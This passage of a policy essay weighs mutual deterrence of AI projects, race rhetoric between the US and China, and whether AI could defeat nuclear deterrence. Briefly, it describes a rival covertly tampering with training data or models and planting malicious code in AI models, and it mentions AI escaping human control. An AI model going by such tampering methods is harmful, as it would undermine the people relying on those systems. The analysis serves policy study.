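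They argue that a rival would feel threatened whether the leading country kept control of its superintelligence or lost it. In either case the rival would try to stop the project, and it could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system is disappointing.
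3. The rival openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks them physically, for example with missiles.
5. It widens the conflict or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The second step is modeled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while making the damage look like ordinary faults. Training a large AI model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

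They also think that defence is impractical. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and even harder to enlarge, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. A government that understood this would see that a bid for dominance was likely to fail, and would not make one. In the example of the declining state, the rising state would gain nothing by trying to rise, so the shift in power that causes the war would not occur.

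Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists but that governments must maintain it. They recommend that states make their escalation ladders clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and to develop better cyberweapons so that they don't have to use missiles. Finally, they recommend inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. An AI system might inspect a site and report only whether it complied with the rules, which would keep the site's secrets from the other side.

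Most controversially, they want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The comparison is imperfect because an attack by either superpower would have been suicidal, whereas MAIM would leave governments vulnerable to attacks that are meant to be low-risk enough for a rival to carry out.

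### The objections to MAIM

Researchers at three institutes soon responded. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) came from RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the American government. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would have to change before MAIM met the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Delaney later set out the main objections from all three institutes, alongside the replies, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

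Critics first object that it is unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but an AI project grows gradually, with more chips and longer training runs, so a careful leader could avoid taking any step large enough to provoke a response. Even when AI begins to improve itself may be hard to identify. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries have not announced what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. A rival could also begin with minor sabotage and let its target infer the limits. That may work, but the target would also learn which defences to improve.

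Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the RAND critics writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and doubts that either would have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war. In reply, Delaney points out that AI computing is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that the United States would need a lot of time and money to protect it. China might even succeed without destroying anything. If it planted malicious code in American models, or convincingly claimed to have done so, American commanders might not dare to use them in weapons.

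The last objection is that China would be too afraid of retaliation to attack, or that Washington would ignore its threats. China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But American voters would probably care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might make it easier for Washington to back down by offering to limit its own AI programme. It is less clear that an American president would back down after an attack on American soil, and Delaney allows that hawks might prevail.

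The objections about sabotage and escalation are hard to answer together, because MAIM requires an attack severe enough to stop a superintelligence project but mild enough for a nuclear-armed country to tolerate. Secret tampering is mild but may delay the project by only a few weeks, while missiles might delay it by years but would probably start a war. The proposal works only if there is an option in between, and the best candidate is a cyberattack of a kind and scale that no country has yet carried out against AI companies.

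Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described, and about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Not all of those conflicts would become nuclear, and the estimates are one analyst's guesses. But if they are roughly right, there is reason to worry about a policy that relies on threats of sabotage.

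### Would a frightened government really attack?

Governments have faced a similar choice when a rival was about to acquire nuclear weapons. The Allies sabotaged a Norwegian heavy-water plant in 1943 to keep its output from Germany. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Democracies as well as dictatorships have carried out preventive attacks on weapons programmes.

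In each of these cases, the target had an authoritarian government, and the attackers were already at war with it or had long seen it as an enemy. This fits the idea that states attack because they fear what a rival will do with a weapon. The cases are few, but they also suggest that the United States might be more tempted to attack a Chinese superintelligence project than China would be to attack an American one.

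But the states that suffered these attacks had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Leaders who faced stronger targets have considered attacks and decided against them. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It let China test a bomb in 1964, just as it had let the Soviet Union do so in 1949. Soviet leaders considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, and they too held back. The United States and China now both have nuclear weapons, so this history suggests that an open attack on either country's data centres is unlikely. It is less useful for judging the risk of covert sabotage, which Iran suffered repeatedly.

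An attack can also fail to solve the attacker's problem. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq enlarged its nuclear programme and hid it. An AI programme might be even harder to destroy from the air, because the attacker would have to eliminate the buildings as well as knowledge and software that engineers can copy.

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what would tempt a state to go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. They rate the danger much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI that their findings make the risk depend heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma here for people who want governments to prepare for AI, because they must convince governments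 that it could change the world, but a government that is convinced may be more willing to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would strike first. Superintelligence does not exist, and most politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked a nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of such a war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think a country would be most likely to take a comparable risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

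They also describe a less direct route to war. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. A race would make the island more valuable to both China and the United States and make a crisis there harder to contain. Delaney adds that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on American data centres would seem less extreme. This may be the most plausible way for AI to contribute to a war, because a forecast about superintelligence would only have to make China less willing to compromise in an existing dispute, not lead it to attack.

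### What people did in exercises

RAND has also observed how people reason when presented with a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised the American president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company told them it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for the government's support.

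Participants who believed that AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it argued for a more aggressive response, even though it would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Others, who put more weight on safety, were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

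This is the closest thing to direct evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people more willing to take risks. But it comes from only six runs, and people who already favoured a hard line on China may also have been more inclined to believe that AGI would be decisive. More aggressive responses were not necessarily attacks. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules. Girven, describing the series for RAND, says its goal is preparedness, not prediction.

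The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a breakthrough gave a lasting advantage. In a real crisis, the government would have to rely heavily on the company that claimed the breakthrough, and that company would be asking for money at the same time.

### Ways out of the race

Katzke and Futerman believe that both countries could avoid the race, because neither would want to race if it trusted the other to hold back. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.) This is a *trust dilemma*, in which racing makes sense only for a country that expects the other to race.

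On these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give both countries enough confidence to hold back. But the result depends on how much a country values racing alone and winning. Katzke and Futerman set this value at only 2 because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy at home. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would do better to hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. At 10 or more, it would race whatever it expected the other to do.

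That last case is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND use it to model the race in a 2025 report. They conclude that countries will have reason to speed up until they design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. People who promise that a lead will bring lasting dominance are, in effect, claiming that a country gains more by winning alone. If governments believe them, a problem that inspections could have solved will require penalties for cheating.

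Inspections also have to be possible. Katzke and Futerman draw on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses without learning other secrets. AI in general meets both conditions poorly. They argue that a superintelligence project would meet them better, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the wider economy. That argument is doubtful now that companies use the same kinds of data centre to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman also admit that control would become harder if developers could train a model across many sites or with much less computing power.

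Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect a voluntary halt to work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They think the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept inspections. Katzke and Futerman hope that leaders who understood the danger would need little enforcement. The disagreement is partly about how rational governments are, though both proposals assume a good deal of rationality. MAIM requires leaders to show restraint both when they attack and when they are attacked, while the treaty requires them to agree on how dangerous a technology is before anyone has built it.

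Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose almost the opposite of MAIM. They agree that a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming, lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous. But they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. They draw on the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike reduced the temptation to launch one.

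Whether this would calm a rival depends on how powerful it expects American AI to become. If China thought that American AI was merely useful, it would have little reason to attack data centres that it could disable only briefly. If it thought that American AI was about to become decisive, resilient data centres would rule out the easier kinds of sabotage, and China would have to choose between a much larger attack and submission. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortified data centres for this reason, and warn that even rumours of them could alarm a rival.

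## The case that the claims are overstated and do harm by being believed

Some writers doubt that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others, though people who want a democratic lead in AI and people who fear a first strike both think it could. The doubters worry that governments will run the risks of racing for this power anyway, because speeches and lobbying have convinced them that someone is about to get it.

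### Race talk, a race, and a race won

In November 2017, less than three months after Putin told schoolchildren who would rule the world, two Cambridge researchers finished a short paper about this kind of language. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated three dangers that people tend to run together:

1. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It makes cooperation look naive, and it may start a race.
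2. A race can do harm even if nobody wins. Developers cut corners on safety, and countries become more likely to fight.
3. A victory can do harm, because it concentrates power in the hands of the winner.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, hoping these would encourage countries to work together.

The trust dilemma shows how talk could start a race. The payoffs are the same (10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 0 for holding back alone), with 9 for racing alone. A country that sees a 60% chance of the other holding back expects 6 from holding back and 5.8 from racing, so it holds back. If a speech then convinces it that the other is probably racing already, and its estimate falls to 40%, it expects 4 from holding back and 4.2 from racing, so it races. The other country sees this and races too. The false claim that the two were in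 a race has then come true, though believing that the winner would rule the world would not make it so.

Writers on military technology raised related doubts at about the same time. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Michael Horowitz argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a battleship, so there would be many AI arms races rather than one. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre wrote that a perceived race that led everyone to deploy unsafe systems was a greater danger to countries than falling behind.

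Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his later chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he said the story of an American-Chinese race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He argued that a race needs two participants, and that almost everyone telling the stronger versions of the story was in the West. He did see a race to AGI, but among companies, most of them American.

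This argument is mainly about whether China is racing, not whether superintelligence would be decisive. Superintelligence might be decisive even if China has no interest in pursuing it. The United States could then take its time, so the claim that it must hurry or lose would still be wrong. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, but fear that it will feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely believed.

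By June 2026 the criticism had spread well beyond AI researchers. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collected essays against the arms race framing from contributors including the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro.

### Who told the story, and what they wanted

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies used the story of a race with China. The study follows the story from 2017 into Trump's second term and compares what people said about China with what they wanted from Washington. It draws largely on public material, including newspaper advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress, companies' submissions to the government, and press reports on contracts, donations and appointments. Lu based much of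 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* on the study.

| When | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars from the government |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | America would fall behind Chinese companies | No tight limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
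| 2021 | A national commission on AI, with Eric Schmidt in the chair | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, through a campaign it funded | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese "authoritarian AI" | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data |
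| 2025 | The American Edge Project, with money from Meta | A patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead | No such patchwork |

OpenAI's 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it as a reason for every proposal.

Other research also describes how competition with China is used to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites talking points that Zuckerberg prepared for his 2018 testimony, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found the race story in arguments against antitrust and privacy rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that one chief executive in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 instead warned senators against adopting China's regulations,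 which made regulation itself sound un-American.

Lu's best evidence that such claims influenced policy concerns export controls. Schmidt's commission asked for tighter controls in 2021, and the Biden administration imposed them in October 2022. The people who prepared them included a former member of the commission and others from a Washington research centre that studied the same questions. Lu writes that the policy came partly from a belief that whoever achieved AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

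Other cases are weaker. An official who looked into Altman's story of a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The governor of California vetoed the safety bill, but he said he objected to it because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same story. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports on an event where Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Each position suited the speaker's company. Since the story can be used to support both policies, it may do more to justify a policy than to determine which one a government chooses.

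Tracing who used the story, when, and for what purpose can't show what Washington would have done without it. American fears had some basis in Beijing's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Sullivan gave military reasons for the chip controls that do not depend on AGI. The researchers also have connections of their own. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder also paid for work at two of the institutes that Lu names as influences on Biden's policy. Lu discloses the funding, which if anything gives the site a reason to criticize those institutes less harshly.

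### A lead in what?

Motives aside, it is hard to tell what many dominance claims predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead and avoided losing control of their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. The next day, the debate coach Bauschard (2026) replied in *The Race to What?* that this was an "incomplete link chain", a debater's term for an argument with missing steps.

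He first asks what China would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. The size of the gap also matters. A lead in cyberattacks would be a serious advantage if the other side could neither detect them nor recover from them, but a lead of a few points on a leaderboard might change nothing. A lead also has to last long enough to use. An American company could release the best model in September, and a Chinese company could release a better one in October.

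A better AI model gives one state power over another only if several further steps succeed. With drones, for example, the model might have to design them better or fly them better, the country would need the minerals, energy and factories to build them in huge numbers, and its armed forces would have to learn to use them. The other side would also have to find no adequate defence, and its nuclear weapons would have to fail to deter the attack. Even if each of these five steps is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is only about one in three. Drones are not the only possible route, though, and a government that saw a one-in-three chance of conquest would be right to act on it. These odds are therefore a reason to ask for the steps that a claim leaves out, but not to ignore the claim.

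Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but he treats the same AI as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. Amodei partly anticipates this objection by mentioning the risk that Chinese projects would lose control. But the problem also applies to an American lead. A technology powerful enough to make factories, alliances and nuclear weapons irrelevant might also be too powerful for its owners to control, so anyone making the boldest claims of dominance has to explain how the leader would stay in charge.

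Others focus on how long a lead would last. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI wins for good.

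Rendall and colleagues cite *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, for the point that nothing guarantees an American victory. The possibility of losing is a problem for anyone who uses a dominance claim to argue for racing, because the greater the winner's advantage, the worse it is to start a race that the other side might win.

A state that can dominate others may not want to. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, not whether it will threaten other countries. Many claims about dominance do fail to address intent. But the article judges just as quickly that China is the more trustworthy power abroad, and it never mentions Taiwan.

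### Interested speakers can be right

A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. In the mid-1930s Winston Churchill, who was out of office and attacking the government, overstated the size of the German air force. But he was right about the danger, and anyone who dismissed him as an ambitious politician would have missed that.

Companies can also profit from scepticism about these claims. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. A reader who discounts Anthropic's claims because Anthropic profits from them should discount Nvidia's too. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies that promote the race story to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged information and a stake in competitive policies. They add that some of today's speakers probably believe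 what they say. The companies' privileged information is a reason for suspicion, but it also makes their claims worth hearing, since few outsiders know as much about what the newest systems can do.

If a lead in AI could become decisive, silence about it would do harm, because governments would be slow to protect models from theft or to develop ways of inspecting one another's projects. In a statement published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith says that America's advantage in computing power "will last only if U.S. and allied policy preserves it". A government is unlikely to adopt such a policy unless it believes the advantage matters. Rendall and colleagues add that the disbelief that makes a preventive war less likely may also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

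The critics can answer that people can still warn that superintelligence might be decisive without adding that their own country must get it first. Bauschard himself accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. In practice, though, the warning is hard to separate from the call to race. According to the think tank AEI, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that AI was truly transformative and that America must therefore maintain a "decisive lead".

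### Whether belief changes what states do

To show that exaggerated claims harm international stability, critics need evidence that governments believe the claims and act differently as a result. The claims would do little harm if Washington would have restricted chips and Beijing would have built up its AI industry without them.

Amadori and colleagues quote journalists who spoke privately with senior Biden officials and got the impression that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The officials were blunter in private than in public, which suggests that they meant what they said.

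The next administration had different beliefs about AGI and a different policy. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25% fee (Babic and Wong, 2026). Because the rival was the same, the contrast is consistent with the idea that beliefs about AGI affect policy, but it doesn't prove it, since Nvidia's lobbying and the prospect of revenue also favored the sales. Trump's later post that whoever wins AI wins also seems inconsistent with those sales, unless he agreed with David Sacks that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to develop its own.

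There is less evidence about Beijing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country can influence whether its opponent races, so it should not treat a race as certain. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's talk of a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. This is one person's remark, but it describes the kind of harm that critics of race rhetoric predict.

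In the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), countries that were behind often started a conflict even when the leader had taken great care over safety. This only hints at how real governments would act, because they have to decide whether to believe a forecast, while players accept the premise of a game.

Chinese officials also have American policies to respond to, not just American claims. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect, in which American technology controls and China's response lead each side to go further. A government that loses access to advanced chips has reason to build its own whether or not it takes Amodei's essays seriously. Isolating the effect of the claims on Beijing would require a case in which it changed its plans after an American claim that came without new restrictions. But the claims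 could also start a race through their effect on Washington alone. If American officials cut off chips because they expect AGI to be decisive, China may race to replace them even if its own officials don't believe the claims about superintelligence.

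## Whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent

China and Russia can both respond to defeat with nuclear weapons, so a country with far better AI might win every battle against either of them and still have its largest cities destroyed. Neither economic growth nor swarms of drones would prevent this. An AI lead would therefore be decisive against these two rivals only if AI could also prevent their nuclear retaliation.

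In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the weapons before anyone launches them, disable the networks leaders would use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Strategists call the complete destruction of an enemy's arsenal a *splendid first strike*. Weapons on submarines and trucks make such a strike especially difficult because the attacker has to find them first.

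### Why 95% is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles, and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five missiles survive. The chance that the attack destroys all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
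| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Missile defence helps the attacker only partly. If interceptors stopped 90% of the missiles that survived a 95% effective strike, the chance that none got through would rise to about 61%, leaving about a 39% risk that at least one nuclear missile would reach the attacker's territory.

In practice, failures often have a common cause. An attack that relied on a single piece of malware might disable every missile or none. A 95% chance of success would then mean a 95% chance of disabling all 100 missiles and a 5% chance of facing all of them. That is a much better bet for the attacker than the table implies, but only if the attacker has good reason to believe the 95% estimate.

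The attacker also has very little time. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and any missile that survives the first wave may be launched before a second arrives. Silos are easy to find, but the missiles in them are among the quickest to launch. The attack therefore has to reach silos, submarines, trucks and airfields almost at once.

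### Finding submarines

Missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might pick out a submarine by combining signals too faint to be useful separately, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that satellite radar can sometimes detect.

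Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a way to track submarines across whole oceans. A large fleet of radar satellites would look for their wakes, and other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. But the wakes are visible only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather, so the plan would depend heavily on the drones. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that small drones could carry enough power to keep following a submarine, or could send reports through seawater quickly enough.

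A country can also protect its missile submarines by jamming sensors or playing recordings of the submarines through decoys. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own ships and sensors protect them. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

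From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Americans never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union, but the episode shows that a country that adapts slowly can be vulnerable for years.

### Tracking mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. Finding them means searching huge numbers of images for a few kinds of vehicle, a task AI does well. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are many photographs to train the AI on.

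The area an attacker has to hit grows with the square of the delay. If analysts take an hour to find a truck in a satellite image and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive, a truck travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 60 km, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. AI that made the analysis instant would reduce the radius to 20 km and the area by a factor of nine, to about 1,260 square kilometres. That is still large, and AI can't shorten the missile's flight. To reduce the area further, the attacker needs weapons stationed nearby, or a way to follow the truck continuously and redirect the missile in flight.

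Cheap countermeasures can undo much of this. A country can cover stretches of road with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could shoot down the satellites, though that would be provocative. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may help the hider more than the seeker by making deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine".

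Recent wars give both sides of this argument some support. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* notes that in June 2025 Israel greatly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and that Ukraine had attacked Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. It concludes that China's forces, many of them in new silos, are more vulnerable than their numbers suggest. But Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. If even a few of them had been nuclear, the Israeli campaign would have been a catastrophe for Israel.

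### Shooting down the missiles

A defence of the whole United States would have to track perhaps hundreds of objects flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads within half an hour. Winter-Levy says a system now under discussion might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and might help design lighter interceptors. But it would need good data on decoys to recognise them, and rivals can hide their decoys or stage misleading tests.

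Attacking with missiles has been cheaper than defending against them. Pimpale illustrates this with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. He argues that AI could reverse the attacker's advantage by automating engineering, and that it might then be affordable to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. In his example, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

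His evidence for the tenfold fall is also incomplete. He cites two rocket companies that spend 49% to 69% of their money on research, development and administration. Even if AI eliminated that spending, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he thinks AI could also bring. Some parts, such as the devices satellites use to find their orientation, do cost far more than their materials.

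### Disabling command and control

The attacker might instead prevent the enemy's leaders from ordering retaliation. A cyberattack could blind early-warning systems or block messages to the forces, and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. This is the hardest route to judge from outside, because both the flaws and the defences are secret.

Nuclear-armed countries have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The weapons need little modern computing, and LawAI notes that missiles can run on technology that 1950s engineers would recognise. An attacker would also have to keep its access to the network secret for months or years, because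 a country that discovered the intrusion might see it as preparation for war.

A cyberattack would therefore probably delay retaliation instead of preventing it. Even a short delay could help an attacker who had already located the submarines and trucks. But the cyberattack's success would depend on the other parts of the attack, and if those failed, it could make a false alarm or a panicked launch more likely.

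### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would fundamentally change nuclear deterrence. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He starts from an older point by the strategist Thomas Schelling that nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army.

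North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. America has thousands more warheads, yet it has not even been able to make Kim Jong Un stop building them. Fearon concludes that enormous economic growth from AI would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that only wants something from it. A country would need a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to avoid this competition in risk.

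Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to provide either. A first strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended the first time, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Simulations would rest on guesses about the enemy, so an AI could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. Some facts are also unavailable to any intelligence. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, an AI could not predict the route before the order goes out.

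Fearon also expects the weaker country to respond, even if it lacks AGI. It could disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, hide weapons on the seabed, or move its submarines into a lake such as Baikal or Qinghai, where foreign navies couldn't follow. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

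People who believe AI could give a country a decisive advantage can always answer by imagining a more powerful AI, one that finds every smuggled bomb or controls the minds of enemy leaders. Fearon replies that if AI could do this, countries would have little reason to race for it, because they could not trust even their own governments with such power.

He accepts that AI could still help a country seize territory that its rival considers less than vital, or disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological weapons. But he sees no reason to take extreme risks to get AGI first.

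Fearon's point about testing is his strongest, but it applies to the defender too. China can't test whether its missiles would survive an American attack. If AI convinced its leaders that most of them would not, they might back down in a crisis without an American attack. They could still bid in Fearon's auction, because even a 20% chance of losing several cities would terrify American leaders, but their bid would be weaker.

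The other weakness is that the defence Fearon describes works only if a rival sees the danger early enough, because new submarines, decoys and delivery systems can take years to build. Lalwani, who shares most of Fearon's doubts, says that a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus".

### Could faster science overtake the countermeasures?

An undersea-sensing example that Pruet and colleagues wrote for OpenAI illustrates how AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent. In the example, AI packs a century of research into the 2030s. Before the last Columbia-class submarine deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be when that submarine retired.

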